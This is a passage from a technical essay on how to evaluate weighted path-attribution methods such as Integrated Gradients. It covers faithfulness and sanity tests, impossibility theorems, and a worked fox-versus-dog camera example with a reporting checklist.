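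Han and colleagues found the same dependence in a neural network that predicts life expectancy. They altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how little the output changed. When they replaced the features with zero, IG, gradient × input, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion (removing one feature at a time) did best. When they added random noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best. IG and gradient × input fell in the same group despite being at opposite extremes of path weighting, so the result is better evidence about multiplying by the feature's value than about g.

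The direction of the test also matters. Kwon and Zou report that no single method does well both when features are added in order of importance and when they are removed in that order. They retuned the weight for each test, so WeightedSHAP can explain the same prediction differently depending on the test.

A photograph with scattered black pixels also resembles nothing in the training data, so the output may fall because the image is strange rather than because the missing pixels mattered. One remedy, ROAR, removes the top-ranked features from the training images, trains a new model and measures how much accuracy drops. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, though it requires a lot of computation. However, it evaluates the retrained model rather than the original. If two pixels carry the same information and the original network used only one of them, a retrained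 network can switch to the other and lose no accuracy.

Sarpong and Commey also describe work by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that popular faithfulness measures correlate weakly with each other. The method that ranks highest on one measure often ranks lowest on another. A weight that scores best on a single measure may therefore do so because of the measure chosen.

### Maps that look right

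For any weighting g, a clean map can come from the photograph itself, because every weighted IG score multiplies an average gradient by the pixel's change from the baseline. Suppose the baseline is black and the gradients are pure noise of equal strength everywhere. A pixel with brightness 0.9 then typically gets a score nine times as large as a pixel with brightness 0.1. If the software displays absolute values, a bright dog on a dark background will stand out even though the gradients contain no information about it.

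*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. One replaces the network's trained weights with random values, layer by layer or all together. The other trains the network on shuffled labels. The map should change substantially in both. According to Sarpong and Commey, IG passed both tests, while guided backpropagation, known for its sharp images, failed both. Guided backpropagation changes how gradients pass back through the network, and its maps can stay much the same even after all the trained weights have been replaced.

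A weighted method should pass these tests, but passing them is not enough to justify its weighting. The tests are also unlikely to distinguish between path weights, since randomising a network changes its gradients along the whole path. The comparison should use the same clipping and smoothing as the published maps.

A map can match human expectations without showing what the network uses. If an X-ray classifier relies on a hospital's watermark, a map that highlights the lungs would look right to a radiologist, even though a faithful map would highlight the watermark. Scores that measure a map's overlap with an object's outline have the same weakness, because the network may not use the object. The PWIG maps of brain scans have only this kind of support.

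Kwon and Zou also argue from appearance. They show handwritten digits on which WeightedSHAP marks the last stroke of a nine and the Shapley value misses it, and they call the WeightedSHAP maps "noiseless and intuitive". But they chose these digits because the two methods' recovery errors differed greatly, so the images illustrate that difference and are not independent evidence.

### Planting a feature with a known effect

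A fairer test uses a feature whose role in the network the researchers already know. Sarpong and Commey describe a procedure for text classifiers in which Bastings and colleagues insert artificial shortcut words into the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on them, and check whether an attribution method ranks those words near the top. Confirming this reliance is essential because a model may not rely on a shortcut that its designers expected it to use.

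Among the weightings in earlier sections, Beta Shapley comes closest to passing such a test. Kwon and Zou deliberately corrupted some labels, so they knew which ones were wrong and could use them to check their preference for small training sets. But this evidence concerns training examples, and no path weight discussed so far has comparable evidence for input features.

A planted-feature test of path weights would need careful design, because the type of feature planted can determine which weighting scores best. A bold mark that the network recognises at low contrast acts like x₁ in (2x₁ − x₁²) + x₂², so a baseline-end weight gives it extra credit. A faint mark that matters only near full contrast acts like x₂ and gets extra credit from an input-end weight. If a benchmark contained only bold marks, baseline-end weights would score best for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

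The test should therefore include both kinds of mark and compare the size of each mark's score with the measured effect of removing that mark. Checking only whether the mark ranks first would favour weightings that exaggerate its score, as the weight 2α does when it gives x₂ a score of 4/3.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Users often read a positive score as a sign that increasing the feature would increase the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods that are both complete and linear can't support this inference in general. Linear here means that in a model with one separate term per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own term alone. IG and the Shapley value satisfy both conditions.

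Their theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output behaves when one feature moves a short distance from its current value. The user must choose between two hypotheses, such as "rising" and "falling", from the attribution alone. The worst-case probability of recognising a rising model and the worst-case probability of recognising a falling one sum to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside this short range and that the model class is rich enough to include simple piecewise-linear functions.

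For example, suppose a model has one feature, the baseline is 0, the input is 1, and the user wants to know the slope close to 1.

| Model | Slope from 0 to 0.9 | Slope from 0.9 to 1 | IG | Weight 2α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.22 | −1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| C | 1.47 | −1 | 1.22 | 1 |

IG gives models A and B the same score, although one rises near the input and the other falls. The weight 2α separates A from B but isn't complete, and it gives A and C the same score. Giving up completeness therefore only changes which models get the same score. Reporting both scores doesn't solve the problem either, since a model with more segments can match both.

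The same construction works for any g that puts some weight outside the range of interest, because the slope there can offset the slope inside the range. Li and colleagues trace the theorem to linearity, which weighted IG keeps. But dropping linearity isn't enough. IDG squares the slope in this example, so it gives a score of 1 both to a model that rises at slope 1 throughout and to one whose slope changes to −1 at 0.9.

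If all the weight lies between 0.9 and 1, model A scores 1 and models B and C score −1. This weight avoids the counterexample because it is local, not because it is incomplete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a related result, that the plain gradient always detects whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. But a local weight can't show what happens above 1, because a model that goes flat just beyond the input has the same gradients along the whole path as one that keeps rising.

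Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets, training ten networks on each. They tested how well attribution methods could identify whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. IG and the Shapley value performed close to random guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, none of which guarantees completeness, could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method performed close to random guessing.

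Their alternative is to test the model directly by changing the feature many times and recording the output. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) starts from a different point but reaches the compatible conclusion that common explanations give the user no new information about an arbitrary model, though they can be informative if the model is known to be simple or robust. The case for a path weight should therefore include evidence about how the model behaves along the path.

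### A worked procedure

Suppose a wildlife camera uses a classifier to tell foxes from dogs. At dusk, the pixel values of a scene fall to about half their daylight level, and the classifier gives "fox" a lower probability. The camera's operators want to know which pixels account for the drop.

1. State the question. The output is the fox logit minus the dog logit, and the comparison is between the daylight photograph and a copy with every pixel value halved.
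2. Derive g. With a black baseline, the half-strength copy lies at α = ½. IG from this copy to the photograph weights the path by 0 before ½ and by 1 after it. Normalised, the weight is 2 on the second half. The unnormalised scores sum to the change in output between the two images, so they are complete for this question.
3. Fix the choices before viewing any maps. The operators write down g, the baseline, the number of steps, the tests and the way they will display the scores.
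4. Compute the scores with g, with uniform weight and with the reversed weight g(1 − α), which is 2 on the first half of the path.
5. Test all three on photographs that played no part in earlier choices. If several photographs show the same animal in the same place, they should all be on the same side of the split.
6. Repeat the calculation with slightly different versions of g and report how far the scores move.

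The reversed weight is a useful control because it is as far from uniform as g and, under the white-noise model, gives scores with the same variance, here twice IG's. If both g and its reverse beat IG, the improvement probably doesn't come from the chosen half of the path being especially informative.

For the model (2x₁ − x₁²) + x₂², the normalised scores are (0.5, 1.5) with g, (1, 1) with uniform weight and (1.5, 0.5) with the reversed weight. Halving g's scores gives (0.25, 0.75), which are the amounts the output rises when x₁ alone or x₂ alone increases from ½ to 1. Starting the weight at 0.4 instead of 0.5 changes the normalised scores to (0.6, 1.4), and starting it at 0.6 gives (0.4, 1.6). The second feature ranks first with all three starting points, but the ratio of its score to the first feature's ranges from 2.3 to 4.

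To match the question, the tests on real photographs should halve pixel values instead of turning pixels black. One test can dim pixels in order of attribution and record how quickly the output falls. A second can dim random groups of pixels and compare each change in output with the group's total unnormalised score. The first test depends only on the ranking of the scores, while the second depends on their sizes and signs, so a weighting is less likely to pass both by chance.

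Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist, R1 to R10, for reporting attributions. A path weight has no item of its own and fits best under R5, with the path. The entries for the camera could read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| R1: model and output | The network and its training data; fox logit minus dog logit |
| R2: features and display | Single pixels; signed scores without clipping or smoothing |
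| R3: baseline | Black image |
| R4: meaning of absence | A pixel at half its daylight value |
| R5: path, with the weight | Straight line; weight 2 from α = ½ to 1; 200 steps on that half |
| R6: axioms | Linearity, symmetry, dummy and implementation invariance; completeness only for the change from half strength, before normalisation |
| R7: numerical error | Change in the scores when the number of steps doubles |
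| R8: sanity checks | Results with random network weights and with shuffled labels |
| R9: faithfulness and stability | Both dimming tests; largest change in the scores after a small change to the photograph |
| R10: known weaknesses | No credit for black pixels; no information about brighter scenes |

The results for g belong beside those for the uniform and reversed weights and any others the operators tried. If g does no better than uniform weight on the dimming tests, the operators have no evidence that it suits their question better than IG does. If g does better on the ranking test but its scores predict the changes in output poorly, they can use it to choose which pixels to inspect, but not to measure how much each one contributed.
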